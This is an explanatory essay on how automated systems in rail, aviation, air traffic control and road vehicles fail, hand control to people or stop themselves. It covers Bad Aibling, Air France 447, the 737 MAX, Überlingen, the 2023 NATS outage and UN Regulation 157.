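The eastbound signal stayed at stop because the westbound train already had permission to use the track, but the dispatcher concluded that the equipment had failed to release the line after an earlier train. A substitute signal is a set of white lights that authorises a driver to pass a main signal that is at stop or defective. In Germany, the driver could then continue without running on sight (the British "at caution"). The dispatcher could switch on the substitute signal even if the interlocking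 had not secured the route. The equipment recorded each use, but this did not prevent mistaken use.

Before using the signal, the dispatcher should have confirmed that the previous train had cleared the line. He relied on the lights on his panel instead, which the rules did not allow while the line was locked. The track he was about to use was empty at that moment, but it was unsafe because another train had permission to enter it from the far end. The ban on sending a train towards one that already has such permission appeared in the operating rules only in the definition of a technical term, so dispatchers had to make the connection themselves. If he really thought the equipment was faulty, he should also have ordered the eastbound driver to run on sight.

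The panel made the mistake easier to make. A yellow strip lit up when a train had a route on the line west of Bad Aibling, but on the line to Kolbermoor the strip stayed dark, and the indicator nearest the controls he was using showed that the line was locked but not in which direction. A 1984 instruction had called for direction indicators and a separate action to change direction on lines like this one, but existing equipment had to be upgraded only as funds allowed, and the indicators had never been installed.

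The dispatcher also had no colleague to contradict him. The rules often assumed that each station had its own dispatcher, who would offer trains to the next station and accept trains from it, but he controlled both stations alone. He was waiting for the westbound driver to call from Kolbermoor, as drivers usually did when trains were due to pass there. No rule required the call, and the driver had a clear signal and no reason to make it.

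The dispatcher twice came close to preventing the collision. While trying to clear the supposed fault, he pressed an override key together with the button for the eastbound block signal, which had no effect. Pressing the same key with the button for the westbound signal would have put the Kolbermoor signal back to stop. When he later realised what he had done, he chose an emergency call that reached track workers and neighbouring dispatchers but not drivers. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung concluded that calling the trains at that moment could have prevented the collision.

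The dispatcher had been playing an online game on his phone. The investigators could not determine whether he would have forgotten the route without it. The game may explain why he forgot, but it does not explain why one person could then cancel the protection against that mistake. A correct stop signal is of little use if a dispatcher can assume it is a fault and send the train anyway.

### Limiting what the human can authorise

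Pachl (2018), a German professor of railway operations, argues in *Das Ersatzsignal* that the conditions that once made the substitute signal reasonable no longer held. The signal was introduced on Berlin's suburban lines in the late 1920s to save staff from carrying written orders to trains waiting outside stations. Station staff operated it after checking by eye that the platform track was empty. In 1943 the railway made it standard to operate the signal without any check by the interlocking, and in 1948 the western railways extended it to nearly all main signals to speed up traffic. A dispatcher controlling a distant station could then use it without seeing the track.

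Other railways keep more of the protection.

| Railway | Rule when a main signal will not clear |
|---|---|
| Germany, at the time of the collision | The substitute signal bypasses the interlocking, and the driver need not run on sight |
| Switzerland | The first train after a fault always runs on sight |
| Netherlands and some North American railways | The signaller can use the auxiliary signal only once the route is locked, and the driver runs on sight |
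| New South Wales | A train that passes on a subsidiary signal runs at restricted speed |

In New South Wales, RailSafe also forbids signallers to use a subsidiary signal as the sole authority for a through train to pass a starting signal. The signaller at Bad Aibling did roughly what this rule forbids.

The Swiss rule is unusually strict. The first train may not run at normal speed, even if the dispatcher has every indication that the track is free. Later trains may, but only if the dispatcher can make all the required checks. Pachl reasons that the decisive mistakes almost always happen during the change from normal working to the fallback, when the dispatcher has just been surprised, is under time pressure and may misidentify both the fault and the trains. Most of that uncertainty is gone once one train has passed safely.

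The delay is modest. A train that covers 5 kilometres at 40 km/h instead of 100 takes seven and a half minutes instead of three. Pachl adds that Swiss railways are known for punctuality, though that may be more because their equipment seldom fails. A later article on System Bahn argues that if rare fallback procedures noticeably delay traffic, the real problem is that faults are too frequent. That is a good answer, and frequent faults also make dispatchers quicker to assume a fault.

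Running on sight would have been only a partial remedy at Bad Aibling. It protects well against a stationary train or a broken rail, but a driver who stops can still be hit by an oncoming train whose own signal is clear. A slower eastbound train would have reduced the force of the collision and given the dispatcher longer to notice his mistake, but the westbound train would still have had permission to proceed.

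The investigators suggested a more direct protection: making the substitute signal impossible to use when a train has permission to come the other way. The dispatcher could still deal with a real fault, but could not override the most important information. However, the interlocking may be wrong about the oncoming train. In that case the dispatcher would first have to return the opposing signal to stop and confirm with the oncoming train's driver that the train was standing still, which takes longer but checks what he had forgotten.

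Their formal recommendations to the infrastructure companies were less specific. They asked for a risk-based review of when dispatchers can use the substitute signal, with technical or operating conditions to reduce the danger. They also recommended more simulator practice and rules for establishing whether there is a fault at all, a step the existing rulebook left out. The two emergency calls were to be merged so that a dispatcher in a hurry could no longer choose the one that drivers don't hear.

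## Airliners: automation that disconnects and automation that acts on bad data

Unlike a train, an airliner cannot stop while somebody looks for a fault. When its automation disconnects, the pilots must take over within seconds, often without knowing why. The Air France flight 447 accident in 2009 began with an abstention, when the autopilot disconnected because its speed readings no longer agreed. The crew then lost control of an aircraft that could still have flown normally. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in 2018 and 2019, began with an error. A control function pushed the nose down because one sensor was wrong, and pushed it down again after the pilots had corrected it.

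### Air France 447: from disconnection to impact

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. At about 02:02 UTC the captain went for his scheduled rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed.

According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

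| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls, steered left against a roll and pulled the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display became valid again, with the aircraft above its cruising height and still climbing |
| 0:46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up |
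| 1:37 | The captain returned to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stopped |
| About 2:12 | The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the stall warning started again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hit the sea, and everyone on board died |

The pilot's first reaction is fairly easy to understand, because the autopilot had cut out at night, in turbulence, and the aircraft was rolling. The blocked probes had also made his altitude display drop by about 330 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height the aircraft had not lost. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling back on the stick. He may have been starting a climb he had wanted to make earlier, or he may have been too focused on levelling the wings to watch the aircraft's pitch.

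The pilot barely needed to adjust the nose, because in alternate law the controls hold the aircraft almost level without input. The engines were giving too little thrust for level flight, so the aircraft would eventually have slowed to a stall if he had done nothing. But gentle roll corrections and a little more thrust would have given the crew time to look for the fault. The speed display on his side was wrong for at most 61 seconds, but the aircraft took less time than that to leave the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly.

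### What the crew could see and hear

An alarm sounded immediately at the disconnection, but no message identified the speed readings as the cause. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and stall protection. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. When the stall warning began, the bars were indicating slightly nose-up.

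The stall warning stopped working during the stall because the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings that the warning needs. When the pilot lowered the nose, valid readings returned and the warning sounded again, and when he pulled up, it stopped. The BEA found that at least twice he apparently responded to the renewed warning by pulling up. The crew had no indication that the warning had stopped for lack of valid readings, so the wrong action, pulling up, seemed to correct the stall.

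Airbus and Air France had a fallback rule for this fault, the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which the crew fly at set values of pitch and thrust and switch off the flight directors. Both copilots had practised it in a simulator some months before, but in that exercise the airspeed readings disagreed without the many messages that appeared on the night. Neither copilot called for the procedure. No crew in the earlier A330 and A340 incidents that the BEA studied had applied the procedure's emergency manoeuvre either. The airline, manufacturer and regulators still regarded the procedure as adequate protection, because those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths.

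The crew also lacked clear leadership. The captain had implicitly made the pilot flying his stand-in before the other copilot reached the cockpit. The other copilot had more than twice as many flying hours and a management post at the airline, and he took the lead after the disconnection, though neither of them said so. He told the pilot flying several times to descend but didn't give him a target altitude or pitch. One minute and 32 seconds after the disconnection, he took the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying anything. On this aircraft, neither pilot can easily see what the other is doing with his sidestick.

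Nobody on the ground noticed the loss for hours. Radio contact over that part of the Atlantic was often poor, so controllers treated the silence as normal. An automatic position link would probably have alerted them that the aircraft was losing height, but the crew had been unable to connect because of an undetected formatting error in a flight plan. The first alert went out about six hours after the crew's next message was due.

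### Why a person who rarely acts is badly placed to take over

Bainbridge had explained why such handovers go wrong 26 years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

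Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. An operator who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again, and may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. The pilot flying Air France 447 moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop, and his inputs helped to keep the aircraft rocking from side to side.

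Whoever takes over also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who must take over suddenly, or a driver who gets a few seconds' notice, has no such preparation. The Air France captain had even less information, since he returned to a stalled aircraft and two colleagues who could not say what had happened.

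Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. An operator also cannot check the decisions of a computer that works faster and considers more factors than a person can. Operators take over only when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they are likely to have less.

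An aircraft, unlike many plants, can't simply shut down, so she recommends that operators practise a few responses until they are automatic, to gain time. They also need regular hands-on work, or simulator sessions if that is impossible, and training in general strategies, because no list of procedures covers every fault. The machine should "fail obviously", because automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is too large to correct. Operators of the best systems get the least practice, so their training may need the most spending.

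Air France 447 supports much of this, though it doesn't clearly show that automation erodes skills. Neither copilot had ever trained in flight to hand-fly an airliner at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. That fits a different warning in Bainbridge's paper, that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. An internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained from scratch for the airlines, had poor piloting abilities. But a review of one airline without a comparison group can't separate the effect of automation from that of long flights, which give each pilot few landings. The more experienced copilot on Air France 447 had made nine landings in six months. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked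 for the same problems in three other fields, using case studies, which can show that a problem exists but not how fast a skill decays.

Air France changed its crew training after the accident. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed and to recover from full stalls. This should fill the most obvious gap, since the Air France copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, where the margin before the stall warning is much larger than in cruise. Surprise is harder to recreate because, as the BEA observed, crews in a simulator more or less know which failures are coming. Instructors can recreate some of it by not announcing the fault, though pilots in a simulator still expect something to go wrong. Short periods of hand-flying on ordinary flights would also help pilots keep the habit of flying by hand.

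### The 737 MAX: acting on one sensor

The crews of the two 737 MAX flights were already flying by hand when the trouble began. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later.

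NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, describes the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down twice, the first time for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up each time. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps in. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

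Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and disconnected its motor with two cutout switches. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and they trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. The Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019) found that the written defect entry was incomplete and that engineers did not fix the fault. The override had kept one flight safe, but the next crew had to find the answer for themselves.

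On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain only partly corrected it, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped further trim movement but left the aircraft out of trim. It also disconnected the electric trim they could have used to correct the problem quickly, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact they seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and after two brief corrections MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

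The official accounts differ on how much the crew contributed to the crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023) objected that they had paid too little attention to human performance. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the crew left the thrust at its take-off setting. The thrust setting is part of a full explanation, but it does not excuse a design in which one bad sensor could force the crew to counter repeated nose-down inputs.

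### The four-second assumption

Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise such a failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint. The crew who saved the aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash took three minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS.

One reason is that Boeing had tested only part of the failure. In its simulator, the stabiliser moved unexpectedly, and pilots had only that movement to respond to. In real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Each warning indicated a different problem, and some had their own checklists. A stall warning means the nose is too high, but the actual danger was that MCAS was pushing it too low.

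Boeing relied on the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots trimmed, and started again later. Pilots whose corrections seem to work have less reason to suspect a runaway. The pilots also didn't know what to look for. Euronews (2019) reported the Indonesian finding that nobody had told them how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

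The tests may also have understated how severe the failure could be. According to Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, the simulator tests never moved the stabiliser to the system's full limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing told the NTSB that they did. Even if Boeing was right, a single movement to the limit is much easier to manage than several in a row. The Indonesian investigators found that repeated activations could leave the aircraft so far out of trim that pilots could not hold it level with the control column alone, although Boeing had assumed they could.

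Maintenance and crew errors also contributed (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). But Boeing had assumed that the pilots would respond in time, so it classed the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which meant weaker design requirements. The A330's airspeed procedure had created similar false confidence. In both cases, engineers and regulators counted the pilots' response as a safeguard without checking whether ordinary crews would recognise the fault.

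### Turning an error into an abstention

After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. Boeing also limited it to one activation per false reading and capped its effect so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. The US aviation regulator had listed reliance on a single sensor and repeated activation as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022).

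Boeing redesigned MCAS to do nothing when the two sensors disagree, rather than risk acting on a false reading. As a rough illustration, suppose that each sensor reads falsely high on ten flights in every million, and that the two fail independently. The old design, which used one sensor on any flight, would act wrongly on ten flights in a million. The new one would do so only if both sensors failed together, which would happen on one flight in ten billion. However, MCAS would be unavailable on about 20 flights in a million, because a fault in either sensor now disables it.

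Losing MCAS matters only if the aircraft also reaches a high angle of attack. The pilots then have to control, without its help, an aircraft whose nose tends to rise when it is already too high. If aircraft reached a high angle of attack on one flight in 10,000, independently of sensor faults, MCAS would be missing when needed on one flight in 500 million. On these invented figures, the trade-off is very good. The real trade-off is probably somewhat worse, because a faulty sensor may still set off the stick shaker and false speed warnings, and a crew distracted by them is more likely to let the nose get too high.

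Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one. A third would let the system disregard a single faulty sensor and keep working, though it would add equipment to fit and maintain. But extra sensors do little against a cause that affects them all. If one sensor failure in a hundred affected both sensors alike, MCAS would act wrongly on one flight in ten million, a thousand times as often as if the sensors failed independently. The Air France A330 had three sources of airspeed, and ice disrupted all of them. The other two changes to MCAS are therefore worth having, because if both sensors agree on a false reading, the system can still act, but only once and with a force the pilots can resist.

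The A330's autopilot worked much like the new MCAS, comparing its sources and disconnecting when they disagreed. Disconnecting was still dangerous because the autopilot had been flying the whole aircraft, while MCAS only adjusts how the aircraft handles in a rare condition. A crew who lose MCAS in ordinary flight can carry on as before, but they should know it is off so that they keep well away from high angles of attack.

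### Überlingen: two orders at once

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are at risk of colliding, their systems coordinate the instructions so that one climbs and the other descends.

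TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. At about the same time, the air traffic controller, who had not kept the aircraft far enough apart, told the Tupolev to descend. In the BFU transcript, one member of the Tupolev crew pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb faster.

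The rules at the time did not settle which order the crew should obey. In the findings reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, the investigators call the international rules and the operators' and manufacturer's instructions incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. Two crews could therefore each have followed their own instructions and still collided. The investigators also criticise the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating, for years, one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

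International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS order even when it conflicts with the controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to a TCAS order must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. The rules bar an override that would seem natural elsewhere, because each order is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. A pilot who descends when ordered to climb may be flying towards an aircraft that is descending on a TCAS order.

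Coordination is only part of the reason TCAS comes before the controller, since the crews' movements would also have been consistent if both had obeyed the controller. A better reason is that TCAS gives an order only when two aircraft are already dangerously close, which usually means that the controller's plan has failed or somebody has departed from it. By then there is no time to discuss who is right. The controller is working from a radar picture and has to speak to the crews in turn, while TCAS exchanges data directly between the aircraft and gives both crews their orders almost at once. The Tupolev crew had seen the other aircraft and still chose the wrong direction.

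TCAS can also give a wrong order, for instance if an aircraft transmits a false altitude. If pilots could override it whenever they disagreed, they would correct some of these errors but also reject some correct orders. They have seconds to judge another aircraft's height, often in the dark, and a mistake can kill everyone on both aircraft. The rule therefore allows a crew to refuse only when obeying would endanger their own aircraft, such as by flying it into the ground. Pilots carry out TCAS manoeuvres themselves, so they can refuse by not making them, whereas the 737 MAX crews had to work out what was moving the stabiliser before they could stop it.

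## The 2023 shutdown of UK flight-plan processing

When their equipment fails, air traffic controllers can accept fewer flights, an option that a crew in the air doesn't have. This keeps the remaining aircraft safe, but it strands passengers. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, restricted flights for seven hours after a single flight plan stopped the software that processes all flight plans. NATS found no safety incidents as a result. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours.

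### How a valid plan stopped the system

An airline's flight plan gives the aircraft's type, speed and route, which is partly a list of named points called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to the countries that need it. At NATS, a program called FPRSA-R picks out the UK part of the route and passes it to the system that supplies the controllers' screens.

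At 08:32 the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, it took the exit point from Eurocontrol's longer list and searched for it in the airline's original plan. The airline had not listed that point and did not have to, so the program tried the next points along the route until one matched. The matching code was DVL, which meant Deauville in northern France on Eurocontrol's list but Devil's Lake in North Dakota in the airline's plan. The aircraft would pass Devil's Lake, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville, hours before it reached the UK, so the program had produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it.

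A built-in check caught the contradiction, and the program disconnected itself to avoid passing the route to controllers. An error inside the program had led it to give no decision on any flight.

The program had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without this happening. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold, and says the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict. NATS had given the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, a design guide that covered duplicate waypoints, but the supplier's programmers accidentally left that step out. Even without predicting the combination, testers who checked the program against the guide step by step would have had a good chance of noticing the omission. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel had expected both companies to test for it.

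### Why the backup stopped too

Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and foresee conflicts between them. If the screen shows the wrong route, a controller may expect the aircraft in the wrong place and have no reason to suspect an error. NATS therefore wants the software to stop when it can't produce a reliable route. Stopping also sets off an alarm, so the engineers knew of this failure at once.

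The backup was in a separate room and had its own hardware, power supply and data feed. It took over immediately, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped for the same reason. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

NATS and the supplier told the panel that the backup was there mainly to cover hardware faults, and it suits that purpose well. But because the backup runs the same program, it cannot protect against a flight plan that always stops that program, just as having three sources of airspeed did not protect the Air France A330 from ice.

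A backup running different software might have kept working. NATS has such backups for its most critical systems, including radio and radar, but considers them too expensive for flight plans. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of another air traffic company that used one for this purpose. A cheaper precaution would be to stop the main system from passing the backup a plan that has just shut it down. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included this.

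### Six hours to clear one message

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both copies of the program stopped |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers tried to restart the software |
| 09:06 | They phoned the on-call specialist, who helped remotely |
| 10:12 | The specialist and the duty manager agreed that he should drive in |
| 10:43 | NATS told Eurocontrol that it needed to restrict flights |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrived |
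| 11:53 | NATS contacted its design expert for the system |
| 12:39 | The design expert called the supplier |
| 12:58 | The supplier told NATS how to isolate the plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumed after tests |
| 18:03 | NATS lifted the last restrictions |

From the start, engineers decided how to repair the system, while operations supervisors and traffic managers decided how many flights the controllers could handle. The on-site engineers were generalists who each covered 50 to 60 systems, and they were not allowed to do a full restart of the hardware. The shutdown happened on a public holiday, one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. NATS sets its engineering roster by planned maintenance and plans none on public holidays, so the specialist who could do the restart was at home and had to drive 95 minutes to the site.

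The restart could not have worked, because the message system that feeds FPRSA-R keeps a plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed it. FPRSA-R had not confirmed this plan, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the message system resent it and FPRSA-R stopped again. Staff had paused the flow of new messages, but this plan was in a different queue. They believed that no data was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault.

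NATS waited more than four hours to call the supplier, which had built both systems and found the answer within 20 minutes. NATS's procedure escalated the problem one level of expertise at a time and set no deadline for moving to the next. At 10:58 managers discussed bringing in the design expert, but nobody contacted the expert for almost an hour. No single person was in charge of the whole incident. NATS accepts that one person with oversight might have got help sooner, but warns that one person can lose track of a complex incident.

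The system was back in service one hour and 48 minutes after the call to the supplier. If NATS had called at 10:12, when it had run out of routine remedies, a repair at the same pace would have restored the system at noon. Restrictions would probably still have begun at 11:00, but NATS might have avoided the drastic cuts that followed. This estimate may be optimistic, because the engineers' earlier work helped the supplier rule out other causes.

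Airlines and airports received no official notice until 10:45, and several smaller ones first heard of the problem from the media. NATS was concerned that earlier warnings might cause more disruption than they prevented. The airlines and airports told the panel they would rather be warned of a fault, even if it turned out to cause no disruption. Their argument is stronger, since an airline can prepare for disruption without cancelling flights.

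### How the backlog grows

The system behind the controllers' screens holds flight data for the next four hours, so controllers could keep working at first. But stored plans go out of date as flights change their speeds, routes and departure times, and staff had to enter those changes by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, NATS estimates that after about two hours staff can no longer keep up with the changes, however much data is stored. NATS's own investigation found that some staff had expected to need restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

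The program processes about 800 flight plans an hour in a busy period, while staff can enter about 60 by hand. The staff had seven terminals, but incoming plans reached them through a single printer, in a format they had to translate.

If plans arrive at a rate of *a* an hour and staff process *m* an hour, the backlog after *t* hours is

(*a* − *m*) × *t*.

With 800 plans arriving and 60 processed each hour, the backlog would grow by 740 an hour. It would reach 1,480 after two hours and about 4,400 by 14:27, when automatic processing resumed. At 60 an hour, staff would need about 73 hours to clear it, even if no more plans arrived.

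Faster typing would hardly help, because even if staff doubled their rate to 120 an hour, the backlog would still grow by 680 an hour. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million a year, to reach 80% of the automatic rate by hand. The backlog would then still grow by 160 an hour. The panel agreed that hiring them was not worth the cost.

The alternative is to reduce incoming work. NATS limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00, while it still had stored data, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The last limit was below the manual rate because staff were busy updating flights already in the air, which NATS could not hold back. Any system that refers cases to people can build up a queue like this if many cases arrive at once, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut.

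Once the program was running again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes, according to NATS (2023). At that speed, a backlog of 4,400 plans would take about 12 minutes to clear. The backlog of passengers lasted the rest of the week because airlines had little spare capacity. Suppose an airline cancels a 180-seat flight that is 90% full. If later flights are equally full, each has 18 empty seats, so the airline needs nine of them to carry the 162 passengers.

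### Should one plan have stopped everything?

The panel concluded that the design should have allowed the system to quarantine the plan and continue processing the rest. Staff already corrected the few plans that the automated systems rejected on an ordinary day. NATS received this one about four hours before the aircraft was due in UK airspace, and the team could enter 60 plans an hour, so there would have been plenty of time if the system had referred the plan to them. NATS said in its preliminary report that removing the message would clearly have been a better way to handle this error.

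NATS later defended the shutdown to the panel, saying that the error had prevented the software from completing the checks required to release the plan for manual handling. That explains why the software could not refer the plan, but not why its designers gave it no way to do so when it could not complete the checks.

NATS also said that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. This is a better argument, because a program with a general fault might send bad data about other flights. But the program could have tested this by setting the plan aside and trying the next ones. At 800 plans an hour, one arrives every 4.5 seconds, so a rule to stop after three failures in a row would detect a general fault within about 15 seconds. The rule would miss a fault that corrupted plans without triggering any check, as would the existing design.

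The supplier objected that the system must never lose a message, because later messages amend earlier ones. If a plan disappeared unnoticed, an aircraft could reach UK airspace with no data on the controllers' screens. This is a good reason not to delete a doubtful plan, but the system could instead quarantine the plan, keep any amendments with it and alert the staff.

NATS had little financial reason to make shutdowns rarer. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the incident cost £75–100 million in total, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS expected to pay a penalty of about £1.8 million (roughly 2% of the total), plus the cost of the repair. Chow's rule implies that a company that bears so little of the cost of abstaining will set its system to abstain too readily. NATS replied that greater liability might discourage it from restricting flights for safety. The panel disagreed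 and recommended stronger incentives, though it thought unlimited liability would be disproportionate to NATS's revenue.

### What NATS changed

NATS quickly added filters to catch flight plans with the same features and trained operators to recover the system if one got through. It installed a software patch on the night of 18–19 September 2023. It also replaced the conference-call system that had frustrated airlines during the incident. By the time of its final report, it was working on triggers for when to call in more senior help.

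The filters and the patch should prevent the same failure, but another unusual plan could still stop both copies of the program for a different reason. The panel considered the lack of a quarantine a design weakness, but none of its 34 recommendations was for NATS to add one. In nearly all its recommendations to NATS, the panel asked it to review or consider something, such as its software testing, its use of identical backups or its engineering cover on busy days. NATS could therefore carry them out without changing how the program handles a plan it can't process.

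The panel reported that NATS planned to replace the program in 2030, along with the system behind the controllers' screens. The target was once 2015. By 2030 the staff who know the old systems well will have retired, so if the replacement is delayed again, NATS may depend even more on its supplier to diagnose a fault.

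## Automated road vehicles: handing over, stopping and misjudging

NATS could hold aircraft on the ground while it looked for the fault. A car whose automation fails is usually already moving in traffic, so designers rely on one of two fallbacks. Either a person in the car takes over, or the car brings itself to a stop.

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation by level, and the level determines which fallback applies. As The Star's *UN* (2024) describes the levels, a Level 2 driver must watch the traffic throughout. At Level 3, the driver isn't driving while the system is on but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to step in quickly, at least within limited areas, so the car must be able to stop by itself. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere.

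Both fallbacks begin when the system detects that it can't carry on. A car that has misjudged the situation may start neither, as in Tempe in 2018, or the wrong one, as in San Francisco in 2023.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the Level 3 procedure in detail. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed at up to 130 km/h. The driver may use the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for the request to take over is "transition demand", and its term for the automatic stop is "minimum-risk manoeuvre".

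| Time after the demand starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car gives a visual warning plus a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | The warning becomes stronger and includes one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car turns on its hazard lights and starts to brake |
| About 19 seconds, from 130 km/h | The car comes to a halt |

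The last row assumes that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre. The system keeps driving during the ten seconds, so at 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres before braking and another 163 while braking, just over half a kilometre in all. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop immediately.

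Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A system limited to 60 km/h or less may stop in its lane.

The car must also check that someone can take over. It needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it makes a transition demand. Suppose a driver faints at 130 km/h, each step takes the full time allowed, and the stop begins ten seconds after the demand. The car then drives for 55 seconds and brakes for nine, covering about 2.1 kilometres with nobody able to take over, which is acceptable only if the system is still driving well.

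The regulation makes it hard to take control by accident. During a demand to take over, the driver must hold the steering wheel and the system must confirm that they are paying attention before it switches off to hand over control. A driver can override the system at any time by steering or braking firmly enough, but the car may weaken or block an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision.

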